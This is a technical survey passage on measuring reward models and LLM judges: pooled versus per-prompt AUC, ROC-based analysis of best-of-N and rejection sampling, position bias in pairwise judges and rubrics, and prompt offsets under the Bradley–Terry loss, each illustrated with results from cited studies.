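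A pairwise judge's AUC also differs from its accuracy on pairs. By the area theorem, its AUC is the probability that a random pair with the better response first gets higher log-odds than a random pair with the better response second. In the two-alternative model, this equals Φ(d′), whereas accuracy without bias is Φ(d′/√2), the value of H where the curve crosses the line H = 1 − F. If a scalar reward model and a pairwise judge both had a d′ of 1, their AUCs would be 0.76 and 0.84, so comparing the areas directly would wrongly suggest that they differ in discrimination.

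### Pooled and per-prompt AUC

There are two ways to calculate a scalar reward model's AUC over many prompts, and they can give very different results. One is to pool all the responses and compare every correct response with every wrong one, including wrong responses to other prompts. The other is to calculate an AUC for each prompt and average them.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are correct, and all ten score 1. One response to the hard question is correct, and all ten score 0. The pooled AUC is 0.9, because most correct responses belong to the question with high scores. The AUC within each question is 0.5, so the scores don't help in choosing between answers to the same question.

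Pooled AUC can also be lower than per-prompt AUC. Suppose one prompt has a correct response scoring 1 and a wrong one scoring 0, while another has a correct response scoring 5 and a wrong one scoring 4. The per-prompt AUC is 1 for both, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because the first prompt's correct response scores below the second prompt's wrong one. The pooled AUC would fall to about 0.505 with 100 such prompts if the offsets between prompts were much larger than the gaps within them. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss could plausibly behave like this, since the loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt.

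Zhou and colleagues measured the difference for certainty scores, which summarise how strongly a language model favours particular next tokens as it writes. People use these scores to pick or reward responses, as they do with reward models. Across five models and three maths and science benchmarks, one such score had an average pooled AUC of 0.799 but ranked the correct response higher in only 58.3% of correct–wrong pairs from the same question. About 99% of the pairs in the pooled calculation came from different questions, so performance within questions hardly affected the pooled AUC. For Gemma 4-26B, the pooled AUC was 0.763, but the score ranked the correct response higher in only 49.8% of same-question pairs, no better than chance.

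The gap between pooled and within-task AUC is smaller for some verifiers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.75 within tasks and 0.79 pooled for a language-model verifier that scores software patches. The verifier gave higher average scores to tasks that the agent solved more often, which raised the pooled figure.

The choice between per-prompt and pooled AUC depends on how developers will use the scores. GRPO and selection among several answers to one prompt compare responses only within a prompt, so per-prompt AUC is the relevant measure. Pooled AUC is relevant too when developers apply one pass mark to all prompts or choose training data across prompts. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction for confidence-weighted votes. If confidence reflects only how hard a question is, all votes on that question carry the same weight,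 and the weighting cannot change which answer wins.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) compared signals of correctness by their AUC averaged over problems. Several widely used signals had AUCs close to 0.5 on hard problems. With Ministral-3-14B, one certainty score had average AUCs between 0.32 and 0.41 on four benchmarks, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than correct ones.

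Per-prompt AUC is undefined for a prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong, so Zhou and colleagues had to leave out 425 of their 1,290 combinations of model and question. Their average also depends on the weighting. It is 58.3% when every pair has equal weight and 61.5% when every question does.

### Why a larger area can select worse responses

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. As N grows, the returned response comes from higher in the score range, which corresponds to the bottom-left end of the ROC curve. AUC weights the whole curve equally, including the part for low-scoring responses, which are almost never returned.

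Suppose two reward models score responses from a policy that answers a question correctly 20% of the time. Model X scores half of the correct responses above every wrong one, but cannot distinguish the other half from wrong ones. Model Y puts 80% of the correct responses and 20% of the wrong ones in a high-scoring group, and its scores within each group are random. The AUC is 0.75 for X and 0.80 for Y. Their ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 0.14, with X higher to the left and Y higher to the right.

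| Responses generated | Correct with model X (AUC 0.75) | Correct with model Y (AUC 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 30% |
| 4 | 42% | 41% |
| 16 | 84% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

Model Y is better for choosing between two responses, but it cannot exceed 50% because half of the responses in its high-scoring group are wrong. A developer who compared the models on pairs, or tested them only with N = 2, would choose the worse model for N = 16.

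Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given question the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on how often the policy is right and on the shape of the ROC curve. They prove the same for rejection sampling, which generates responses until one scores above a threshold. Let π be the share of the policy's responses that are correct. Rejection sampling then returns a correct response with probability:

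πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

As the threshold gets stricter, H and F approach zero and the ratio H/F approaches S, the slope of the curve at its bottom-left corner. Accuracy therefore approaches πS / (πS + 1 − π). Model Y has a slope of 4 there, which gives its limit of 50%. If some correct responses score above all wrong ones, as with model X, accuracy can reach 100%.

The gain from generating a few extra responses depends on the opposite end of the curve, where nearly every response passes. The two ends can have different shapes, so early results are a poor guide to later ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that any results up to a given amount of computation are consistent with one scoring function that eventually reaches 100% accuracy and another that falls to 0%. If the curve must be concave, meaning that it gets steadily flatter from left to right, accuracy cannot fall, but it could still either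 stop improving or eventually reach 100%. In one of their experiments, two verifiers performed almost identically on a maths question at first and then diverged widely.

The usual signal detection model cannot reliably predict how often the highest-scoring of many responses is correct, because the prediction depends entirely on the most extreme scores, where test sets have the least data. The model assumes that the scores of correct and wrong responses follow two bell curves of equal spread. The ROC curve's slope at the bottom-left corner is then infinite, so any d′ above zero implies near-perfect selection given enough responses. If wrong responses had the wider spread, accuracy would eventually fall towards zero instead.

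Benchmark accuracy is still useful. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven other benchmarks, and the models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. These models varied widely in quality, and a model with much better discrimination tends to have a higher curve along its whole length. Crossing curves matter more when choosing between models with similar scores.

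### Stopping early or taking the best

Rejection sampling can use a good reward model more efficiently than best-of-N. With model X and a threshold above every wrong response, it needs ten responses on average and always returns a correct one. Best-of-10 is right only 69% of the time, because it must return a response even when none in the batch is clearly correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that under weak assumptions rejection sampling is more accurate for the same average number of responses, although the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as that number grows.

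This advantage depends on being able to keep sampling until a response passes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) also covers batches of fixed size, with a limit on how far the selected responses can depart from the policy's usual output. In that analysis, methods based on rejection sampling suited tight limits and best-of-N suited loose ones.

Without such a limit, their result for accepting the first response that passes can be written as:

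gain in accuracy = π(1 − π)(H − F) / (share of responses that pass)

The lenient and strict verifiers from the first section both have a Youden's index (H − F) of 0.5. When half of the policy's responses are correct, the lenient verifier raises accuracy by 19 points and the strict one by 36, but the strict one needs almost twice as many responses to find one that passes.

A strict threshold is harmful when there are few responses to choose from. In Iyengar's software experiments, an agent resolved 32.5% of issues with a single attempt. Submitting a patch only if the verifier scored it above 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

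### False positives in real verifiers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as the share of passed responses that are correct minus the policy's own accuracy. Across 144 combinations of policy and verifier, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement from rejection sampling, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three. Across the 37 models in the wider study, verification helped least when a model checked its own answers. Models that were good at solving problems were also more likely to pass wrong answers from themselves or from their own model family. An ROC curve therefore describes a reward model's performance on a particular policy's responses and may not hold for another policy.

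Iyengar's results for code show how much the policy can matter. On a set of programming problems, the original tests passed 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's programs that failed a more thorough set of tests, and 31% of GPT-4o's. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, and a fixed test suite has no threshold to adjust.

Scalar reward models have an ROC curve, which is traced by varying the score an answer needs to pass. Iyengar compared 19 of these models on wrong maths answers from two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from the larger Llama model more often than those from the smaller one. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. The larger model's answers had mostly received higher scores, whether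 or not they were correct. Such a shift in scores is a move along the ROC curve, and a new threshold corrects it.

Asking several judges can raise d′ without improving selection. Iyengar took verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and compared one random verdict with the majority of nine verdicts. The hit rate rose from 0.931 to 0.955 and the false-alarm rate from 0.507 to 0.534. By the formulas for verifiers, d′ rose from 1.47 to 1.61, but c fell from −0.75 to −0.89. The ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate, which determines how many accepted answers are correct, fell slightly from 1.84 to 1.79. The measured success of selection changed by at most 0.3 points.

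The judges made the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote made those errors more certain. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a majority vote of nine judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge, and selecting from 64 responses became 4.8 points more accurate.

A combined score from many verifiers showed the opposite pattern. Its highest-scoring response was correct 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA it was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for selection using a single judge verdict. As Iyengar notes, the accuracy of taking the top score depends on how often the highest-scoring responses are correct, whereas the accuracy of choosing at random among accepted responses depends on the average for everything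 above the threshold. Determining which is higher requires labelled responses from the intended policy and task.

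## How strong is position bias in judges and pairwise reward models?

A scalar reward model scores each response alone, so it can't favour a response for its position. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for twelve kinds of bias and marked position bias as not applicable to the seven scalar reward models. The evidence on position bias concerns models that see several options at once, usually two responses and sometimes a list of possible scores. Some of these models have almost no position bias, while in others position decides most comparisons. The same model can favour the first position on one task and the second on another.

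### Same-slot choices between summaries

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* gives one of the most detailed measurements. Four language models each summarised 200 science articles from *The Guardian* at about a tenth of the original length. Four judges compared each of the resulting 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. The researchers ran the test once with the article before the summaries in the prompt and once with it after them. The judges had to name a winner, and they chose the same slot in both orders for 24% to 53% of all pairs. The table splits these choices by slot.

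| Judge | Place of the article | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| | after | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| | after | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| | after | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19.3% | 5.9% |
| | after | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Random noise would produce equal figures in the last two columns. DeepSeek-V3.1's figures with the article first therefore reflect almost entirely position bias. GPT-OSS-120b's figures with the article last could reflect noise, or biases that cancel across pairs. GPT-4o-mini made same-slot choices in favor of each slot in both layouts. Because it ran at temperature 0, which removes most randomness, its preferred slot probably varied from pair to pair.

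In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. Moving the article to the other end of the prompt reversed the bias for three of the four judges.

The researchers then allowed the judges to answer "equal". Same-slot choices became rarer in seven of the eight settings, but the share of pairs in which swapping changed the verdict in any way rose in six. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's same-slot choices fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but in another 26% it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. A bonus for one slot can turn a tie into a win for that slot, or a win for the other slot into a tie.

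With the article first and the option to answer "equal", DeepSeek-V3.1 gave that answer in only one of the 1,200 pairs, but the share of pairs where its verdict depended on the order rose from 53% to 70%. The new prompt apparently strengthened its preference for the first slot, which it picked in 84.5% of calls, up from 75.6%.

The option to declare a tie worked better when the judges compared the summaries on four separate criteria and wrote an analysis before each verdict. Order-dependent verdicts then fell by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without the analysis or the tie option. Much of this improvement came from ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%.

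### Estimating direction and size

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimate a bias parameter β for each judge. Each pair of responses, A and B, has its own strength of preference θ, which is positive if A is better, and its own tendency towards a tie, τ. When A comes first, the probabilities of the verdicts "A", "tie" and "B" are proportional to:

e^(θ + β), e^τ and e^(−θ − β)

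A positive β means the judge favours the first slot. When B comes first, β changes sign but θ does not. The tie parameter cancels out of the log-odds of A against B, so β is half the slot effect s defined earlier. Because the judges return verdicts instead of probabilities, the method updates its estimate of β gradually over many pairs. In a test on artificial data, the estimate settled at 0.01 for a judge built without a bias and at 1.40 for one built to favour the first slot.

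The researchers applied the method to three judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. The table counts the pairs in which swapping the order of the responses changed the verdict. The last two columns, calculated from β, show the chance of picking the second of two equally good responses, excluding ties, and the position bias b that gives the same chance.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
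|---|---|---|---|
| First slot twice | 1 | 27 | 38 |
| Second slot twice | 794 | 273 | 68 |
| Other changes | 113 | 29 | 36 |
| β | −2.35 | −0.57 | −0.11 |
| Chance of picking the second of two equals | 99% | 76% | 55% |
| Equivalent b | −3.3 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

The "other changes" are presumably pairs with a winner in one order and a tie in the other. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same slot in both orders, it chose the second slot in all but one case, so noise cannot have caused many of these choices. Its bias is also large enough to override a considerable difference in quality.

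The counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggest a slight preference for the second slot. If the judge had no preference and the pairs were independent, a split as uneven as 68 to 38 would occur in about one in 200 tests. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the judge as effectively unaffected by position, because the plausible range for its β includes zero.

The model gives each judge one β for all pairs, so opposite biases on different pairs can cancel out, as they do for the mixed judge described earlier.

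### What a fixed order does to benchmark scores

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much more damaging case in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They ran pairwise reward models on several benchmarks with the response pairs in their original order, all flipped, and flipped at random. In one of these benchmarks, PPE-IFEval, one response follows checkable instructions and the other does not. PPE-IFEval is part of a collection that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

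RRM-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, was right on 29.6% of the PPE-IFEval pairs with the two responses in one fixed order, apparently the original, and on 75.8% with the order reversed. When the order was flipped at random, it was right on 51.0%.

Flipping every pair changes a model's accuracy only if the correct responses are mostly in one slot. If they were evenly divided, a biased model would lose as many points on one half of the pairs as it gained on the other. Let q be the share of correct responses in the more common slot. Then:

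gap between the two accuracies = (2q − 1) × |H + F − 1|

The two accuracies also add up to 1 + H − F whatever q is, so H − F is 0.054 for RRM-7B. |H + F − 1| can therefore be at most 0.946, and q must be at least 0.74 to produce a gap of 46.2 points.

If the correct responses were always in one slot, the two-alternative formulas would give a d′ of 0.12 and a position bias of about 0.9. If only 80% were in that slot, d′ would be 0.20 and the bias about 1.7. On either assumption, RRM-7B has a substantial bias and almost no discrimination on this task. Its average accuracy over the two orders is 52.7%, and removing the bias would raise it to 53–56%.

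The researchers' own model, Rubric-ARM, was trained on pairs in random order and scored 71.8% and 71.0% on the same two orders. Since most correct responses in this dataset are in one slot, the small gap means that the model has little average bias. Its d′ is about 0.8. On FollowBench, the score of RM-R1-7B, another pairwise reward model, changed by less than a point when the order was reversed. This may be much weaker evidence of low bias, because a strongly biased model's score would also change little if the correct responses were evenly divided between the slots.

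A fixed order can also make a biased judge look accurate. Zhou, Huang and colleagues first showed judges 500 pairs with the better response always in the first slot. Qwen3-8B was right on 86.4%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 79.6%. When the better response moved to the second slot, Qwen3-8B misjudged 45.8% of the pairs it had previously got right, and Claude misjudged 9.6%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in this order was therefore between 47% and 60%, depending on how many of its earlier mistakes it corrected.

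Noise also contributes to the share of lost verdicts. Judge A, which has no position bias, would lose 30% of its correct verdicts after a swap.

### The quality gap between responses

A bonus for one slot changes the verdict only if the difference in evidence is smaller than the bonus. Position bias should therefore affect close pairs most. The two-alternative model predicts how often a judge's choice will change with the order, if the noise is independent on every call:

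| Gap in quality (d′) | Inconsistent pairs, no position bias | Inconsistent pairs, b = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| 1 | 36% | 56% |
| 2 | 14% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% |

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found the same pattern in experiments with six judges, which compared 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. Human ratings of the texts supplied the quality gap for each pair. In both collections, all six judges picked the same text in both orders more often when the gap was large. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 66% of the readability pairs with the smallest gaps (the bottom quarter) and in 96% of those with the largest. For essays, the figures were 62% and 84%.

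Inconsistency can fall as the gap grows without any change in the bias itself. In the table, b stays at 1.25 while the share of inconsistent pairs falls from 69% to 11%.

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency rates are a poor guide to how well a judge ranks texts, because a mistake between two nearly equal texts barely affects the ranking. Gemma-3-4B picked the same text in both orders in only 22% of the readability pairs, and when it was inconsistent, it almost always picked whichever text came first. But its ranking from both orders correlated at 0.68 with the human ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent in 78% of pairs. Asking in both orders turned Gemma's biased verdicts into ties, and its verdicts on clearly different texts were enough to order the collection.

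Across the twelve combinations of judge and collection, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the pairs with the largest gaps, and 0.56 with consistency on all pairs. With only twelve data points, a correlation of 0.56 is too weak to rule out chance.

The argument is strongest for collections whose items vary widely in quality. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more when people compare leading models with similar abilities. Their ranking results also depend on showing every pair in both orders. If each pair had been shown in only one order, Gemma-3-4B's preference for the first slot would have determined most of its verdicts.

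Whether a pair is close depends partly on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* compares MT-Bench, which uses people's preferences between chatbot answers, with JudgeBench, which has harder questions and objectively correct labels. The median share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 13% to 38%, while the shares for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about two fifths. Both of these models agreed with about 96% of the JudgeBench labels, so the differences that confused weaker judges were apparently obvious to them.

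Text similarity is a poor proxy for the quality gap, because two summaries can share most of their words while one leaves out an important fact. In the summary-evaluation study, average similarity (where 1 means identical) was 0.876 for pairs where the judge chose the same slot in both orders and 0.868 for pairs where it chose the same summary.

In swap tests on subjective questions, inconsistency rates can be high across several judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot responses containing advertising. On average, they changed 31.4% of their verdicts about which response was better when the order was swapped, counting changes to or from a tie. The most consistent judge changed 24.4%. The average was lower for labeled advertisements (28.9%) than for unlabeled ones (33.9%), perhaps because the labels made the difference between responses easier to notice.

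### Judges that change direction between tasks

GPT-4o-mini's preferred slot varies across these studies. Yagubyan found that it favoured the first response in 21 of 29 questions. In the two studies of summaries, it favoured the second. The split was 273 pairs to 27 in BayesJudge, and the preference appeared in both prompt layouts of the *Guardian* experiment.

The prompts differed between these studies, but the direction of the bias can also change within one study. When GPT-5.4-mini chose the same slot in both orders, it chose the first slot 97% of the time for readability and 3% of the time for essays. Brocai and Becker saw the same reversal in both Ministral models, and a milder one in GPT-5.4-nano. The two Gemma models favoured the first slot on both tasks.

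The size of the bias also varies between test sets. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second slot on SummEval, but on MT-Bench its share of first-slot choices was only 4.1 percentage points from 50%. A developer who relied on the MT-Bench figure would badly underestimate its bias on summaries. Even within one test set, the average can hide opposing preferences. Yagubyan found that GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with no overall bias. However, position had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions when each was tested separately.

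These reversals make it risky to correct a judge's verdicts with a value of b from another task. The correction could have the wrong size or even the wrong sign, which would make the bias worse.

### Newer models

*Reliability without Validity* allows a comparison across model generations because all 21 of its judges evaluated the same MT-Bench pairs in both orders. It measures position bias as the distance between a judge's share of first-slot choices and 50%. The median distance was 1.8 percentage points for the eight models released in 2026 and 5.0 points for the thirteen older ones.

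Despite this improvement, a company's newer models are not always closer to an even split than its older ones. OpenAI's main models went from 4.5 points away for GPT-4o to 5.3 for GPT-4.1 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. Google's went from 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences between models of the same generation can be larger. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was 12.5 points away.

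A judge can have a low figure on this measure and still be strongly biased on some tasks. GPT-5.4-mini was only 1.3 points from an even split on MT-Bench, but it strongly favored one slot on readability and the other on essays.

The researchers also switched off built-in reasoning, and reasoning might reduce position bias. In the position test by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini lost 7.9% and 9.1% of their correct verdicts when the better response moved to the second slot, compared with 52.8% for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. But these models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and RRM-7B's results on PPE-IFEval show that a model can reason at length and still choose a response by its position.

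### Score options in a rubric

A judge can have a position bias even when it sees only one response. Developers often ask it to pick a score from a rubric that describes each possible score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that this is a multiple-choice question. They tested six judges on four datasets, using ten orderings of a five-point rubric so that each score appeared twice in every position. A judge whose choices depended only on the response would pick each position 20% of the time.

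On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the first option 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often, 27.8% of the time against 16.8% for the last, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Most judges kept the same direction of bias across datasets, unlike several of the pairwise judges above.

When the judges scored several responses to the same prompt, changing the order of the options in the rubric also changed the highest-scoring response on 15% to 41% of prompts. When judges scored several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, in one prompt, the order of the criteria affected the scores too.

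The bias persisted in rubrics with two, three or nine options, and for most judges it was weakest with three or five. A rubric with two options, "pass" and "fail", makes the judge a verifier. If the judge favours the option at the top of the list, listing "pass" first lowers its criterion for "pass" and listing "fail" first raises it. A developer could therefore mistake an effect of option order for a lenient or strict standard.

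## When does a score offset change the outcome?

A scalar reward model's score offset can be a constant added to every score, a prompt offset shared by all responses to the same prompt, or a feature offset tied to a property such as length, formatting or the language model that wrote the response. The effect of each depends on which scores developers compare.

| Use of the scores | Constant | Prompt offset | Feature offset |
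|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing responses to one prompt | no effect | no effect | can change the result |
| Keeping the top 30% of responses across many prompts | no effect | can change the result | can change the result |
| Passing every response above a fixed score | can change the result | can change the result | can change the result |

When every candidate for a prompt has the feature, a feature offset acts as a prompt offset.

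### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry loss comes from a statistical model of 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams and chatbots. It gives each competitor a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

In reward modelling, the scores of two responses to the same prompt determine the probability that people prefer one to the other. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% probability of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The loss for a pair is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the response people preferred.

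*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed true value. An annotator perceives each value with some personal error and picks the response that seems better, and the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. If each error is normally distributed instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which is the two-alternative model used earlier for pairwise judges, but without the position bias. These errors are only the annotators', and a reward model adds its own when it learns from their choices.

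Reward models also have far fewer comparisons per response than chatbot rankings have per chatbot. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with the website Chatbot Arena, where people had made 1.7 million comparisons of 130 anonymous chatbots. A response in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one comparison, so the model has to predict the response's score from its text.

### Why training cannot detect a prompt offset

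Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any amount that depends only on the prompt. Define a second reward model by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so two models whose scores differ by a constant offset have the same loss. They also have the same accuracy on pairs, which depends only on the sign of that difference. In best-of-N sampling, the offset shifts all N scores equally, so the same response still scores highest.

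Ordinary training therefore does not constrain a reward model's offset for each prompt, and ordinary benchmarks cannot measure it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the zero level of such a model as arbitrary for each prompt. Pooled AUC does change with the offset, but it also depends on how well the model ranks responses, so it does not separate the two effects.

Different training data would remove the ambiguity. If annotators compared responses to two different prompts, the score difference would include c(x₁) − c(x₂), and a wrong offset would raise the loss. Sun and colleagues argue for such comparisons. Training on numerical ratings would also work, because the loss would penalise scoring all of a prompt's responses too high or too low.

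Reward models' scores differ a lot between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared six models with human ratings on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. Three of the six models had been trained on ratings instead of pairs, so training on ratings doesn't guarantee a correct level on new prompts. In a related test, all 17 models gave responses to longer prompts lower average scores than responses to shorter ones, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although people rated the two groups about equally helpful.

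### Keeping the best responses across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, by keeping the highest-scoring responses from a large pool. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 2.0 and 1.0, and two responses to another score 1.5 and 0.5. A developer who keeps the top half gets the better response to each prompt. If the second prompt had an offset of 2, its responses would score 3.5 and 2.5, and the developer would keep both of them and neither response to the first prompt.

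Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this kind of selection on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with four responses per prompt and human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They kept the top 30%, or 454 responses. A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83 and a perfect one 3.73. The selections made with the six reward models had averages between 3.20 and 3.33.

The researchers then tried to remove the prompt offsets. Two other language models wrote twelve new responses to each prompt, and the researchers subtracted the average score of these twelve from the scores of the original four. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged. The selection got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, although it should have improved if the differences between prompts had been pure error.

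Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the largest drop in the average rating of its selected responses. The subtraction replaced half of them. The replacements had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the responses they displaced, so the overall average fell by 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33, about three quarters of the model's advantage over random selection.

On HelpSteer, unlike HelpSteer2, some prompts got better responses than others, and about a quarter of the variation in human ratings was between prompts. The raw scores partly reflected this, so subtracting each prompt's average moved selections away from prompts with good responses and towards prompts with poor ones. The prompt-level component of the scores can therefore reflect quality, and only the part that doesn't is an offset. Some of it was probably error on HelpSteer too, because the models' scores varied more between prompts than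 the human ratings did. Even so, the best fraction of each prompt's average to subtract was zero in almost every case.

The result also held for judges that rate responses with a number. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost 0.10 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 0.22. On an instruction-following test, the share of selected responses that followed the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. On news summaries, five of the six did worse and one barely changed.

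In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three reward models that differed only in what they learned about prompt averages. They split the usual squared error on ratings into the error in the differences between responses to a prompt and the error in the prompt's average score. One model learned from both parts, another learned from averages shuffled between prompts, and the third learned only from the differences.

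On 1,123 new prompts, the version with the correct averages selected the best responses. Among the models with 1.7 billion parameters, its selections were rated on average 0.12 points higher than those of the version trained only on differences and 0.11 points higher than those of the shuffled version. But the version trained only on differences was the most accurate on pairs, at 76.1% compared with 75.3%, so a developer who chose by pair accuracy would have picked a worse model for filtering.

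Better selection may not lead to a better policy. In a preliminary test, two language-model judges rated policies about equally whether their training data was filtered with or without the subtraction. But one judge gave the same verdict when the responses were swapped on only 22% to 27% of the prompts, and the other on 8% to 12%, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

Another problem with a fixed pass mark is that its effect changes with the overall level of the scores. For five of the six reward models, a pass mark that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. The same model could therefore seem strict as a verifier on one dataset and lenient on another.

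### Good agreement and poor choices

Like pooled AUC, the correlation between a judge's scores and reference scores can overstate how well the judge chooses between responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score, from 0 to 100, four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Three responses came from versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the fourth from a larger one, so the differences were often small.

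The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses. It fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

The overall correlation r combines agreement between prompts with agreement within them. Since 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts:

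r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19)

With an r_within of 0.27, the second term is about 0.06, so only about an eighth of the 0.47 correlation came from agreement that could help choose a response. The rest came from agreement about which prompts had better responses overall.

Ties caused much of the remaining error. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of comparisons between two responses to the same prompt ended in a tie, which left the choice to chance. When the scores differed, the better response had the higher score 68% of the time.

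Landesberg then asked GPT-5 directly which of two responses was better, using 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement that GPT-5 captured rose from 21% to 61%. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5's scores had tied although the reference scores differed. It now picked a winner in 98% of them and was right 79% of the time. Counting tied scores as failures of discrimination would therefore have underestimated the model, which could often tell the responses apart even though its scores were too coarse to show it.

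The 61% applies to choices between two responses, and it is higher because it includes 500 pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful. In a stricter test with four responses, where the judge compared every pair, direct comparison did worse than scoring each response separately for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. Direct comparison also makes position bias possible again.

Better judges reduce the problem. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts. It captured 69% of the possible improvement, compared with 19% for Llama-3.3-70B. All five judges in this comparison had a higher correlation overall than within prompts.

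### A feature offset works like position bias

A feature offset can change which of two responses to the same prompt the model picks. Like a bonus for the first slot, it adds to the score gap when the better response has the feature and reduces the gap when the worse one has it. The formulas for position bias therefore apply, with "has the feature" in place of "shown first". When the response with the feature is better, H is the share of pairs in which the model picks it. When that response is worse, F is the share in which the model picks it. A positive b means a preference for the feature.

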